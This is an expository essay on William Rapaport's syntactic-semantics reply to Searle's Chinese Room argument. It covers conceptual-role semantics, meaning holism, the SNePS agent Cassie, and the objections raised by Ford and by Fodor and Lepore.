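# William Rapaport's reply to Searle: meaning as a symbol's role in a network

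## Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for meaning

In 2002 William J. Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, published "Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics", an answer to the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). Searle had argued that no computer understands a language just by running a program, because a program only manipulates symbols by their form, and form is not enough for meaning. Rapaport claims that form can be enough. In his view, what an expression means to whoever understands it is the role it plays in their complete system of expressions, and a computer can have such a system too.

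### The Chinese Room

Searle's argument began as a response to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. If asked whether he ate it, a reader will answer no, although the story leaves this open. So would one of Schank's programs, because it had information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers took this to mean that the machine literally understood the story, and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called their position "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

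Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory describes. He imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese characters look to him like squiggles. Someone gives him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which symbols to hand back in response to the ones in that batch. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes, which is what "formal" means here. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script (Schank's name for the background information), the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them,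 that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, retold the story with baskets of symbols and a rule book, and added a sample exchange. The people outside use the symbols to ask him his favorite color. He consults the rules and sends out symbols that mean he likes blue best but is also fond of green, without knowing that anyone has mentioned colors.

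In the 1980 version, the man in the room also receives stories and questions in English, as a control, and answers them as any English speaker would. His answers in both languages look equally good from outside, but he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only that one squiggle follows another. Yet in the Chinese case he has everything a computer running the program would have. Searle concludes that if running the program doesn't make the man understand Chinese, it doesn't make any computer understand it either.

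One reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only a part of a system, and the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorize everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. That last step is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside him understands, which a defender of the reply would deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole in which each of your neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. That would not show that you fail to understand English.

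### The numbered argument

By 1990 Searle had set the argument out in premises, which he called axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore, programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

Searle meant the first axiom to cover more than step-by-step programs. To address neural networks, he replaced the room with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English and who each do the job of a node or a synapse. Since a serial machine can compute anything that a parallel one can, he thought parallel processing did not avoid his argument. He thought the second axiom was obvious. When he thinks about the last presidential election, his words are about the election because he attaches meanings to them.

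The first two axioms don't establish Searle's conclusion without the third. Bricks have no rooms and houses do, but it doesn't follow that bricks in the right arrangement are not a house. Likewise, even if programs are formal and minds have contents, having contents might consist in having the right formal arrangement. Axiom 3 rules this out by denying both that meaning consists in relations among symbols ("constitutive") and that having the relations guarantees having the meaning ("sufficient").

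Rapaport saw early that the dispute depended on whether syntax is enough for meaning. In *A Computational Theory of Natural-Language Understanding*, Rapaport (1987) distinguished Searle's objection that a computer is not biological from his objection that it is purely syntactic. He set aside the first as irrelevant and argued against the second.

Searle's conclusion does not rule out thinking machines, though it is often read that way. He counts human beings as machines, allows that a brain is at some level a computer, and leaves open whether someone could build a thinking thing out of other materials. Later in the same article he adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and infers that any artificial mind would need causal powers at least equal to a brain's. He denies that a program supplies those powers just by being the right program.

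The dispute over the third axiom does not settle whether a machine could feel anything, even if Rapaport is entirely right about syntax and meaning and a machine could understand Chinese in the way he describes. Searle later described his conclusion as being about consciousness and "intentionality" (a thought's being about something), but the 1980 argument does not directly support this change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Someone could hold that running a program creates understanding without creating consciousness, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog and understand no language.

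### Syntax and semantics

The classical definitions of syntax and semantics come from the American philosopher Charles Morris. In *Foundations of the Theory of Signs* (1938), he defined syntax as the study of the formal relations of signs to one another, and semantics as the study of the relations of signs to the objects they apply to. Rapaport (2003) adopts these definitions in *What Did You Mean by That?*. He counts as syntax every relation among the symbols of a single system, including the rules for manipulating them, so syntax in this sense is much wider than grammar. Semantics, classically, always involves two domains, the symbols and whatever they stand for.

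A very small formal system might have two symbols, X and O, and one rule: replace any pair of symbols with X if both are X, and with O otherwise. That is all of its syntax, and anyone can follow the rule without knowing what it is for. If X means "true" and O means "false", the rule calculates "and", because the result is true only when both parts are true. The opposite interpretation fits the same syntax equally well. If X means "false" and O means "true", the rule calculates "or", because the result is false only when both parts are false.

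Searle uses the word "semantics" differently from Morris. His second axiom equates it with mental content, which he describes as intrinsic, meaning that a thought has it without anyone assigning it. In Morris's sense, the symbols in the Chinese Room do have a semantics, since the people outside use them to talk about colors and hamburgers, but the man inside doesn't grasp it.

### Searle's case for the third axiom

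Searle's grounds for the axiom aren't obvious. He introduces it as what the Chinese Room demonstrated. A few paragraphs later he writes that "we know independently" that symbol manipulation cannot guarantee meaning, and calls this the principle on which the room argument works. The argument can't establish a principle it depends on. And if the reply about the whole system has any force, the argument doesn't establish the principle anyway, because the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it.

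Searle also says that the axiom is, at one level, true by definition, and elsewhere that it is a logical truth. This is nearly right under Morris's definitions, which distinguish relations among signs from relations between signs and objects. But two things can have different definitions and still turn out to be connected. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made this point against Searle with an example from physics. Someone who waved a magnet in a dark room and saw no glow might wrongly conclude that light could not be electromagnetic. Searle replied that the explanation of light is causal, whereas symbols as such have no causal powers beyond bringing about the program's next step, so science has nothing further to discover about them. That is a fair point against the analogy, but it doesn't show that understanding couldn't itself be a pattern of formal relations.

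Searle's best argument is that the same syntax can go with different meanings, so syntax does not fix meaning. Suppose the man in the room decides to treat the symbols as moves in a game of chess, and a passer-by looking through the window finds that she can read them as predictions about the stock market. Nothing about the shuffling determines whether the system is producing Chinese, chess or finance, and Searle thinks there is no limit to the readings one could add.

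The system of X and O shows that this argument works on a small scale, but Searle doesn't demonstrate that it works on a large one. It is far from clear that a program able to hold any conversation in Chinese would also make sense, line by line, as chess, and he doesn't construct such a reading. Additional rules can also make a rival reading harder to maintain. If the small system also copied out sentences marked X and threw away those marked O, anyone who read X as "false" would have to explain why it collected falsehoods. Searle would reasonably reply that copying is only another formal operation, which an ingenious interpreter could also reinterpret, and that he needs only one rival reading to survive.

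The argument therefore supports the axiom only in Morris's sense: relations among symbols do not by themselves determine which objects the symbols stand for. To get from there to mental content, Searle has to assume that understanding a symbol requires it to stand for one particular thing. The bored man and the passer-by both assign meanings from outside. Someone who thinks that a symbol's meaning, for the system that uses it, is its place among the other symbols can point out that this place stays the same however outsiders interpret the symbols.

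### Meaning as role

That view of meaning descends from the idea, associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a word is its use. Ned Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, defines conceptual-role semantics as the view that a representation's meaning is its role in the agent's cognitive life, for example in perception, thought and decision-making. The role includes what the representation would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, to grasp "brother" is to be ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother".

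Block's most persuasive example is physics. Students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together by solving problems with them, since the words have no definitions in other terms. He thinks the view also works well for "and", whose meaning one could specify by the inferences from "p" and "q" to "p and q" and from "p and q" back to "p". These inferences go beyond the bare rule for X and O because they concern what a person who accepts one sentence should go on to accept.

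The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars with the first systematic version of conceptual-role semantics. In *Some Reflections on Language Games*, Sellars started from the idea that a language is a system of expressions whose use is subject to rules, and tried to rescue it from an objection he considered devastating to its simplest form. Gauker (2025) summarizes the resulting position as explaining meaning by the rule-governed moves and transitions an expression takes part in, and complains that Sellars never made clear what these moves are. The other main source is Gilbert Harman. Rapaport's seminar reading list, *Conceptual-Role Semantics* (2007), puts Sellars first, followed by five papers by Harman.

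Sellars and Harman do not fully support Rapaport's version, which is narrow, meaning that it depends only on what is inside the thinker. Sellars included "language-entry" moves, which lead from perception into language, and "language-departure" moves, which lead from language into action. Block reports that Harman let conceptual roles extend into the world. A person could accept everything so far about roles and still reject Rapaport's restriction.

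A role theorist must also decide how much of an expression's role counts toward its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out three positions. Atomists hold that each word's meaning is independent of every other word's. Molecularists hold that it depends on a fairly small group of other words, as "kill" depends on "cause" and "die". Holists hold that the meanings of all the words in a language are interdependent, so a change in one changes all the rest. The connections spread quickly, from "squirrel" to "animal", then to "koala" and "Australia".

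The usual argument for holism is that some of an expression's inferential connections must belong to its meaning, and that if some do, all do. Atomists deny the first premise. They typically say that "cat" means what it does because of a causal link with cats, though this account suits "cat" better than "of" or "unless". Molecularists deny the second premise, so they have to say which connections make up the meaning and which merely record beliefs. For example, "bachelors are unmarried" seems to belong to the meaning of "bachelor" in a way that "bachelors are untidy" does not. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine attacked the idea of a principled line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and many philosophers concluded that holism was unavoidable.

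Philosophers have grown more hopeful about separating the inferences that determine an expression's meaning from those that don't, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though the matter is still controversial. Block lists several ways to keep conceptual roles without holism, such as counting only the inferences that a thinker finds compelling without further support, plus whatever those generate. Someone could therefore use conceptual roles to reject Searle's third axiom without being a holist. Rapaport is a holist, however, because he holds that an expression's meaning for an agent is its "location" in a network of all the agent's other expressions.

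## Rapaport's case that a network of symbols can have meaning

Searle once asked whether anyone was willing to say "straight out" that formal symbols are the same thing as meanings. Rapaport quotes the question in the summary of a 1995 essay and answers "Yes". He later divided his case into three theses. The first is that relations between symbols and their meanings can become relations among symbols. The second is that understanding one thing in terms of another has to end with something a person understands in terms of itself. The third is that what is inside a thinker is enough to explain how the thinker understands. In the 2002 paper, Rapaport adds that a theory built on these theses is a form of conceptual-role semantics.

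### Moving the meanings inside

Semantics in the classical sense relates two sets. Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, uses the words "lawyer" and "attorney" as an example. Let W be the set of words, M the set of meanings, and R the interpretation that pairs them:

W = {"lawyer", "attorney"}

M = {LAW-PRACTITIONER}

R = {("lawyer", LAW-PRACTITIONER), ("attorney", LAW-PRACTITIONER)}

The words are synonyms because R pairs both with the same member of M. Combining the two sets gives a single set, U = W ∪ M, with three members. R still consists of the same two pairs, but each pair now joins one member of U to another. Morris defines syntax as the study of relations among the members of a single system, so R now counts as syntactic. In *How to Pass a Turing Test*, Rapaport (2000) makes this his first argument against Searle's third axiom.

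This is trivial as set theory, because every relation between two sets is also a relation within their union. That includes the relation between the word "tree" and the trees in a park. Rapaport accepts this, and says that from God's perspective the relation between words and outside things is both semantic and syntactic. But a computer can't manipulate trees, so the union is useful to it only if M contains internal representatives of trees instead.

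Rapaport thinks the same is true of people. Suppose someone points at a tree and says "tree" to a child. Light from the tree leads to activity in the child's visual cortex, and the sound leads to activity in her auditory cortex. The child links these two patterns of neuron firing, both of which are inside her head. The patterns need not resemble what they represent. Rapaport points out in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* that when someone looks at a pink ice cube, nothing in the brain is pink or cubic.

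Numbers are another example. The psychologist Stanislas Dehaene proposed that people may represent them mentally in three ways: as words, as Arabic numerals and as positions on a number line. In *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room* (2007), Rapaport observes that neurons implement all three, yet the number line gives an interpretation of the other two.

The relation that ends up inside the head therefore pairs "tree" with a representative of trees. Morris had in mind the relation between "tree" and actual trees, and the union does not turn that relation into the internal one. The first thesis does show that a system of symbols can contain something that works like an interpretation. Whether understanding requires any more semantics than that depends on the third thesis.

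### Where understanding stops

People often understand one domain through another. Suppose a pupil solves 2x + 3 = 11 by picturing a pair of scales. She takes three from each side, halves what is left, and finds that x is 4. She understands the equation through the scales, but only because she already understands scales. If she understood scales through something else, she would have to understand that too. Rapaport finds a similar chain of domains in a textbook on language processing, which interprets English sentences in logic, interprets the logic in terms of a database, and takes the database to represent the real world.

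Unless the series goes on forever, it must either stop at a domain that someone understands without the help of another or go round in a circle, which Rapaport would treat as one large domain. In either case, he calls the understanding of that domain "syntactic", which he explains as being conversant with manipulating its symbols. For example, another pupil might solve the same equation without needing the scales, by moving the 3 across and changing its sign, then dividing by the number in front of x. If all understanding rests on syntactic understanding, and computers can manipulate symbols, then a computer can have the understanding on which the rest depends.

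The regress shows that the series ends, but not that it ends in symbol manipulation. It might end in perception or in a practical skill, such as seeing red or riding a bicycle. Rapaport would say that these too consist of patterns of neuron firing and their relations to other patterns. That may be true, but it is a claim about brains that he would need to defend separately.

The algebra example also depends on how much else the pupil knows. She can count, she knows that x is a number, and she could check her answer by putting it back into the equation. Without this knowledge, she would be doing what a calculator does. In his reply to the philosopher James Fetzer, Rapaport agrees that a calculator that finds greatest common divisors doesn't understand what it is doing. He thinks a computer could understand greatest common divisors if it also had a theory of mathematics at the level of an algebra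 student and could explain its reasoning.

So even Rapaport thinks that manipulating symbols amounts to understanding only within a large enough system. In 2000 he listed what a system would need to do to understand language, including drawing inferences, revising its beliefs, making plans, learning, and remembering what it used to believe. The list is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the regress. The list also makes "syntactic understanding" more demanding than the pupil's rules suggest.

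### Narrow and wide meaning

In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound other than H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and his double on the other planet would have had the same beliefs about "water", considering only what was inside them, but the word would have applied to different liquids. In the usual terms, the word had the same narrow meaning for both of them but a different wide meaning. Two-factor theories hold that meaning has both parts, a role inside the thinker and a relation to the world outside.

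Rapaport agrees that one can specify both factors, but he thinks only the inner one explains how someone understands, because a thinker has no direct access to the outer one. He and Stuart Shapiro built Cassie, a computer model of a thinker, in a semantic-network program called SNePS. Cassie might have a node that she expresses as "tree". As her programmer, Rapaport can associate that node with a particular tree, but Cassie can't, because she has only what her sensors deliver. She doesn't use his association when she reasons that something is a tree and so has leaves. Even Rapaport is only connecting his own representation of her node with his own representation of the tree.

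Rapaport accepts that there is an outside world and thinks it causes our internal images. To show that the images are internal, he suggests looking at a small light with each eye in turn. The two views differ slightly, and by crossing your eyes you can see both at once, although there is only one light. This shows that vision involves internal images, but not that the images are what we see. One could equally say that we see the light by means of them.

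His argument is more convincing about reasoning than about understanding. Putnam's two drinkers would reach for a glass in the same circumstances, and we can explain why without chemistry. But a defender of wide meaning could say that part of understanding "water" is having a word that applies to water. An anonymous reviewer of Rapaport's 2000 paper raised a related objection. If a word gets its meaning from a representation, and a representation is something related to the outside world, then that relation still matters. Rapaport replied that the link is merely causal, and that an explanation of a symbol's role can leave out where the symbol came from.

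Rapaport still allows for truth conditions, the ways the world would have to be for sentences to be true. According to his summary of the 2002 paper, a theory can provide them, but only from a third-person perspective. A programmer could compare Cassie's network with his own representation of the world and call one of her beliefs false. In 2010 Rapaport wrote that beliefs are true insofar as the network matches the world, and that thinkers have to take the match on faith. On his account, Cassie can understand a sentence without making this comparison.

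### From the theory to conceptual roles

*Holism, conceptual-role semantics, and syntactic semantics* (2002) first defends conceptual-role semantics and then argues that syntactic semantics is a version of it. In the Helen Keller paper, Rapaport notes that any semantics for a network that does not go outside the network must be a conceptual-role semantics. The symbols start with no meaning of their own, and everything they could be paired with is now another symbol in the same system, so their meaning can come only from their relations to one another. Each symbol is related to others that have relations of their own, so its role depends on the whole system, which makes the theory holistic.

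SNePS represents beliefs as nodes joined by labeled arrows. For "humans are mammals", one node stands for the class of humans, another for the class of mammals and a third for the proposition. Arrows labeled "subclass" and "superclass" lead from the proposition to the two classes. An exclamation mark on the proposition's node shows that Cassie believes it.

Now suppose that Cassie has only one belief, that a certain object is red. Leaving aside the separate nodes that SNePS uses for words, this takes three nodes: B1 for the object, RED for the property and M1 for the proposition. An arrow labeled "object" runs from M1 to B1, and one labeled "property" runs from M1 to RED. At this stage the nodes' roles are very thin. As Cassie acquires more beliefs, all three roles change:

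| Cassie's beliefs | Role of B1 | Role of RED | Role of M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 is red | whatever has RED | whatever property B1 has | the belief that joins them |
| She adds: red is a color | a thing with a color | a color that B1 has | a belief about a thing's color |
| She adds: B1 is an apple | a red apple | a color that an apple has | a belief about an apple's color |
| She adds: red apples are ripe | an apple that she infers is ripe | a sign of ripeness in apples | a reason to think B1 is ripe |

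The two original arrows never change, and every new role comes from what Cassie adds elsewhere. Rapaport concedes that for some purposes the whole network is too much and a suitable part of it would be better. He and Karen Ehrlich designed a SNePS system to work out the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the surrounding text and from what the system already believes. The system revises its guess each time the word appears and is meant to reach something like a dictionary definition. This is a practical use for conceptual roles, though a critic could accept it and still deny that the system understands the word.

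The English in the table makes the network look more informative than it is. Cassie has no access to the labels on the arrows, which Rapaport says are for the programmers' convenience. If the nodes had arbitrary names, the first row could also represent the belief that something is square. More beliefs would rule out more readings, but two colors with matching connections would still have the same role.

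Neal Jahren, an earlier critic, described "red" this way, as linked to "color" and "apple". Rapaport replied that Jahren had left out a crucial link, to a node for the sensation of redness. That link helps only if something makes the node stand for redness rather than greenness. If its place in the network does this, the problem of matching roles returns. If it stands for redness because red things cause it, the explanation depends on something outside the network.

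### Helen Keller and Jason Ford

Helen Keller, the American author, lost her sight and hearing in early childhood. She learned what words were at a well house, where her teacher spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Rapaport argues that she had been in a kind of Chinese Room and escaped through syntactic semantics. Keller herself thought the key was learning that everything has a name. In Rapaport's analysis, this allowed her to divide what was already in her mind into representations of words, representations of objects, and the naming relations between them.

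The philosopher Jason Ford responded in "Helen Keller Was Never in a Chinese Room". One of his objections, as Rapaport reports it, is that Rapaport and Searle mean different things by their terms. Searle uses "syntax" for something independent of what the symbols mean, whereas Rapaport puts the meanings into the system and calls the result syntax. Rapaport's claim that syntax is sufficient for semantics therefore doesn't contradict Searle's claim that it isn't.

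Rapaport replies that his definitions are more general than Searle's but still cover them. Combining the set of words with the set of concepts does not change the relations within each set. It makes the relations between words and concepts part of the same system, without introducing any rules that depend on meaning. He adds that if Searle is talking about meanings in the outside world, syntax is insufficient for them, but so is everything else, and humans have no better access to them than computers do.

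Rapaport has the stronger argument on this objection, partly because of what Searle said about robots. Searle considered putting the man from the Chinese room inside a robot with a television camera, and argued that the camera would only give him more symbols. If the camera's signals are formal symbols by Searle's standard, then linking them to Chinese characters is formal manipulation by the same standard, and Rapaport can fairly call it syntax.

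Ford's other objection is harder to answer. Keller could connect the finger-spelling with the feel of water, but the man in the room receives only characters and cannot connect them with experiences of what they stand for. Ford thinks Keller's case is irrelevant to computers unless their sensors can provide experience that is meaningful before any program operates on it. Otherwise, he says, Rapaport is assuming that symbols from sensors acquire meaning automatically.

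Rapaport responds by adding images and other sensory signals to the room's input, and he does not claim that the man could learn everything about hamburgers just by reading about them. That is a reasonable position, but Searle's original room contained only writing. Keller was never in a room like that, and to that extent Ford's title is right.

Rapaport also asks what could make an experience meaningful in advance. Searle's answer is biology, which Rapaport considers empty because it amounts to the claim that brains have whatever powers produce understanding. Rapaport thinks a new symbol acquires meaning when it joins an existing network. If a mind starts blank, its first uninterpreted symbols become the background against which it interprets later ones.

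It is hard to see why linking two uninterpreted symbols should give either of them a meaning. Ford would say the link worked for Keller because the cool water already meant something to her. Rapaport would say this earlier meaning was itself a set of connections, perhaps with thirst, cold and cups. He is right that "biology" doesn't explain the meaning, but this doesn't show that connections do.

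### Does the man in the room understand Chinese?

Rapaport's definition of syntactic understanding has the awkward consequence that the man who has memorized all of Searle's rules already understands Chinese, at least syntactically. He is thoroughly conversant with manipulating Chinese symbols, even though he can't tell which character means "hamburger".

In a 1990 commentary, Rapaport argued that the man in Searle's Chinese room does understand Chinese, in the sense that he is executing a process that understands it, even if he denies it. By 2000 he preferred to attribute the understanding to the man together with his rule book. He imagines a Chinese speaker's brain protesting that it only fires neurons and doesn't know what "understanding Chinese" has to do with it. He thinks the man's denial is no better as evidence against understanding than the brain's.

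Rapaport notes that in 1959 the logician Hartley Rogers described a man in a box who computes by following written instructions. Rogers treated the man, the box and the instructions together as the computer, which sets a precedent for counting the whole system. But Rogers was describing what does the computing, and Searle would deny that computing is understanding.

In the same 2000 paper, Rapaport claims that only a native speaker of Chinese is qualified to judge whether the room understands. He compares the man to Dorothy in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, who denies being a witch although the Munchkins, whose idea of a witch is the relevant one, are sure that she is. This argument is weak because people who know what a word means can still be wrong about a particular case. Rapaport also does not treat good conversation as enough to show understanding, since in 2010 he excludes machines that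 produce humanlike behavior by looking up their replies in a table.

Rapaport could give a better answer using his own theory. The man who memorizes the rules has two separate networks in his head. His word "hamburger" is connected to lunches, smells and prices, while the Chinese character is connected only to other characters and to rules for using them. Nothing joins the two networks, so he can't translate, and conceptual-role semantics predicts that he will say he doesn't understand Chinese. Rapaport comes close to this answer when he says that a man who mapped the Chinese terms onto his English ones would understand Chinese in a sense that even Searle would have to accept.

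On this account, the man's skill with the symbols doesn't make him understand Chinese, because the symbols are not connected to the rest of what he knows. If anything understands, it is the system that uses the Chinese network. But in Searle's original version, that network has no nodes for the sight or taste of a hamburger. In the Keller paper, Rapaport thought that a system could learn "quite a bit" of semantics from the relations among its symbols, but in his later reply to Ford, he thought it could not learn everything about hamburgers from text alone.

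## Fodor and Lepore's objections to holism, and the replies

If an expression's meaning is its place in a whole network, as Rapaport holds, any difference between two people's networks is a difference in what they mean. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991), the American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore say that a determined holist could come to accept this. The objection they consider more serious is that the meanings of words combine to give the meanings of phrases, but whole roles do not combine in this way. They write about "inferential role", the part an expression plays in someone's inferences, but they count any tendency of one belief to cause another as an inference, so their arguments apply to Rapaport's networks too.

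### Can two people mean the same thing?

Henry Jackman, in *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, uses two men, Peter and Roger, to illustrate the problem about sharing meanings. When Peter learns that something is a dog, he infers that it tends to like cheese. Roger doesn't, so for a holist they mean different things by "dog". Both men infer that a building is not a dog. But since they mean different things by "dog", these are different inferences, so they also mean different things by "building", and the difference spreads through the whole language.

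It follows that Peter and Roger can't disagree about whether dogs like cheese, because the sentence Peter accepts doesn't mean what Roger's sentence means. If Roger later says that dogs like cheese, he hasn't changed his mind, because he now means something different by the words. Fodor and Lepore add that nobody could translate anything or contradict anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holism also threatens reasoning. Drawing a new conclusion adds a belief, which changes what the words mean, so the words in the conclusion no longer mean what they did in the premises.

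In a 2003 reply, Rapaport traces all these consequences to the claim that no two people ever mean the same thing by what they say. He accepts the claim but denies that it is absurd. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1918 that conversation would be impossible if people did mean the same things by their words. In Russell's example, someone who has walked along Piccadilly attaches a different meaning to the name than someone who has never been to London. The example helps Rapaport less than he thinks, because the two people have different ideas of the same street.

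Rapaport thinks people almost never convey exactly what they mean but almost always come close. They can ignore small misunderstandings and reduce large ones by negotiating. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin 1995) had already argued for a similar position, that holism has these problems in principle but avoids them in practice.

### Cassie and Oscar negotiate

Rapaport treats negotiation as a procedure that a computer could carry out. The hearer forms a hypothesis about what the speaker meant and tests it in conversation, often by asking "By X, did you mean Y?" If the answer surprises him, he revises his beliefs, and he learns from the result. Rapaport imagines Cassie talking to a second agent, Oscar, whose network is the same as hers except that it lacks her belief that a certain object is red. Oscar can still represent both the object and the color.

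Suppose the object is an apple on a table, and both agents believe that red apples are ripe. Cassie asks for "the ripe apple". Oscar doesn't know that the apple on the table is red, so he asks whether she means one in the bowl. She says no, she means the red one on the table. He adds the belief that this apple is red, infers that it is ripe, and hands it to her. This fills the gap in his network without his having to examine hers. In many conversations the missing belief would never matter, and Rapaport thinks the two could then ignore the difference between their networks.

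This is a believable account of how people clear up misunderstandings. Rapaport's networks also make changes of mind less mysterious than Fodor and Lepore suggest. If Cassie stops believing that the apple is red, the node for that proposition can stay in her network without the mark that shows she believes it. The node's role has changed, but it is still the same node she once accepted. This explanation works within one agent but doesn't extend to disagreements between Cassie and Oscar, because they have no nodes in common.

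Rapaport doesn't think people need shared meanings to communicate. In an example from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, a physicist warns her small child about "electricity". Bruner thought that mother and child had a joint referent, something they were both talking about. Rapaport thinks they share only the word. The mother has her own concept of electricity, another concept of whatever her child calls "electricity", and a belief that the two correspond. She compares these two concepts entirely within her own mind, and perhaps only God could compare her concept with the child's directly.

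### How close is close enough?

If negotiation brings people closer to understanding each other, some pairs of networks must be more alike than others. Fodor and Lepore doubt that a theory can explain similarity of meaning if it can't explain sameness of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a husband who says that he and his wife mean nearly the same thing by "cat" because they both believe that cats are mammals and make good pets. But they share those beliefs only if they mean the same things by "mammal" and "pet", and a holist denies that they do. Rapaport's example has the same problem. He says that Cassie and Oscar might share all their other beliefs about red things, but on his theory a single difference changes the roles of all the nodes connected to it.

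Rapaport could describe the example without mentioning shared beliefs. He could pair the nodes attached to the same English words in the two networks, then count how many of the arrows between them match. If Cassie had 1,000 beliefs and 999 of them matched Oscar's, the networks would be very close. This measure compares words and shapes and requires no assumptions about meanings, so Fodor and Lepore's doubt is not decisive. It also fits his remark that a conversation needs only enough structural similarity.

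People can communicate well even when their networks hardly match. Someone who grew up in Omaha has thousands of beliefs about the city that a stranger lacks, but can still tell the stranger that it is raining there. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami suggested counting only the beliefs that matter in a particular conversation. If someone offers you sugar for your coffee, it matters that you both think sugar is sweet, but most of your other beliefs about sugar don't matter. This makes it easier to find similarity between two people's networks, though people who disagree may also disagree about which beliefs are relevant.

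A close match doesn't guarantee that two people are talking about the same thing, either. Rapaport admits that one agent could have chess in mind and the other a battle, with neither ever noticing. He considers this irrelevant as long as it makes no practical difference.

Perhaps the best holist answer is the two-factor theory that Block (1993) defends against Fodor and Lepore in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*. It combines a word's inner role with an outer factor, the word's relation to the world. The inner roles of Peter's and Roger's words differ, but "Dogs like cheese" is true in the same circumstances whichever of them says it. If Peter accepts the sentence and Roger rejects it, only one of them can be right, so they disagree. Two inner roles can also be defined as similar if most of the beliefs that make them up have the same truth conditions. Fodor and Lepore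 ask what holds the two factors together, and why a word couldn't have the inner role of "water" and refer to the number four. That is a fair question, but the theory does explain how people with different beliefs can talk about the same thing.

This answer is awkward for Rapaport, who thinks only the inner factor explains how someone understands. But his account of communication seems to need the outer one. He describes a speaker and a hearer who each have a mental representation of an object, C. The hearer understands if he takes the speaker to be talking about what he himself represents as C. Both representations are of C because C caused them. Without C, the definition implies that the hearer understands whenever he thinks he does.

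### The brown cow

The argument from compositionality doesn't depend on comparing two people. It goes like this:

1. The meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined.
2. The whole inferential role of a complex expression does not depend only on the roles of its parts and how they are combined.
3. Therefore, an expression's meaning is not its whole inferential role.

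Fodor and Lepore call the first premise non-negotiable. It explains how speakers can understand any number of new sentences, and why a language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John. In *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, Fodor and Lepore later called it the "sovereign test" for theories of word meaning, and thought that nearly all theories at the time failed it.

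Their example for the second premise is "brown cow". You can infer "animal" from it because of "cow", and "not green" because of "brown". Suppose you believe that brown cows are dangerous, but not that cows or brown things in general are. You will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" because of that belief, and the inference seems to come from neither word.

The philosopher Hartry Field had defined roles by probabilities: how likely someone thinks one sentence is, given each of the others. Fodor and Lepore argue that this doesn't help. To see why, imagine two farmers who each know of 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, with ten brown cows belonging to both groups:

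| | Dangerous cows | Dangerous brown things | Dangerous brown cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer | 9 of 1,000 | 9 of 1,000 | 9 of 10 |
| Second farmer | 9 of 1,000 | 9 of 1,000 | 0 of 10 |

Both farmers think there is a 0.9% chance that a given cow is dangerous, and the same chance that a given brown thing is. But the first thinks a brown cow is 90% likely to be dangerous, and the second thinks it is certainly safe. So no rule could give the probability for a brown cow from the probabilities for a cow and a brown thing.

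### Keeping only the analytic inferences

A role theorist could reply that only analytic inferences, those that hold by meaning alone, belong to an expression's meaning. The inference from "brown cow" to "animal" would count and the one to "dangerous" wouldn't, so the remaining roles would compose. However, this reply is circular, because it explains meaning by analytic inferences, which are themselves defined by meaning. Quine had similarly objected that attempts to define "analytic" relied on ideas, such as synonymy, that needed explaining just as much.

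If Quine was right to reject the analytic-synthetic distinction, nobody can consistently hold both that meaning is inferential role and that meanings compose. Fodor and Lepore leave open whether to give up the role theory or accept the distinction. They allow that compositionality by itself supports a few analytic inferences, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown", where the conclusion is already part of the phrase. But it doesn't support the inference from "cow" to "animal", and a role theorist needs inferences of that kind.

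Block thinks there are too few analytic inferences to distinguish meanings. For example, cats are animals and grown-up kittens, and dogs are animals and grown-up puppies, but these two patterns of inference differ only in their words. A role theorist who kept only such inferences might preserve compositionality but be unable to distinguish the meaning of "cat" from that of "dog".

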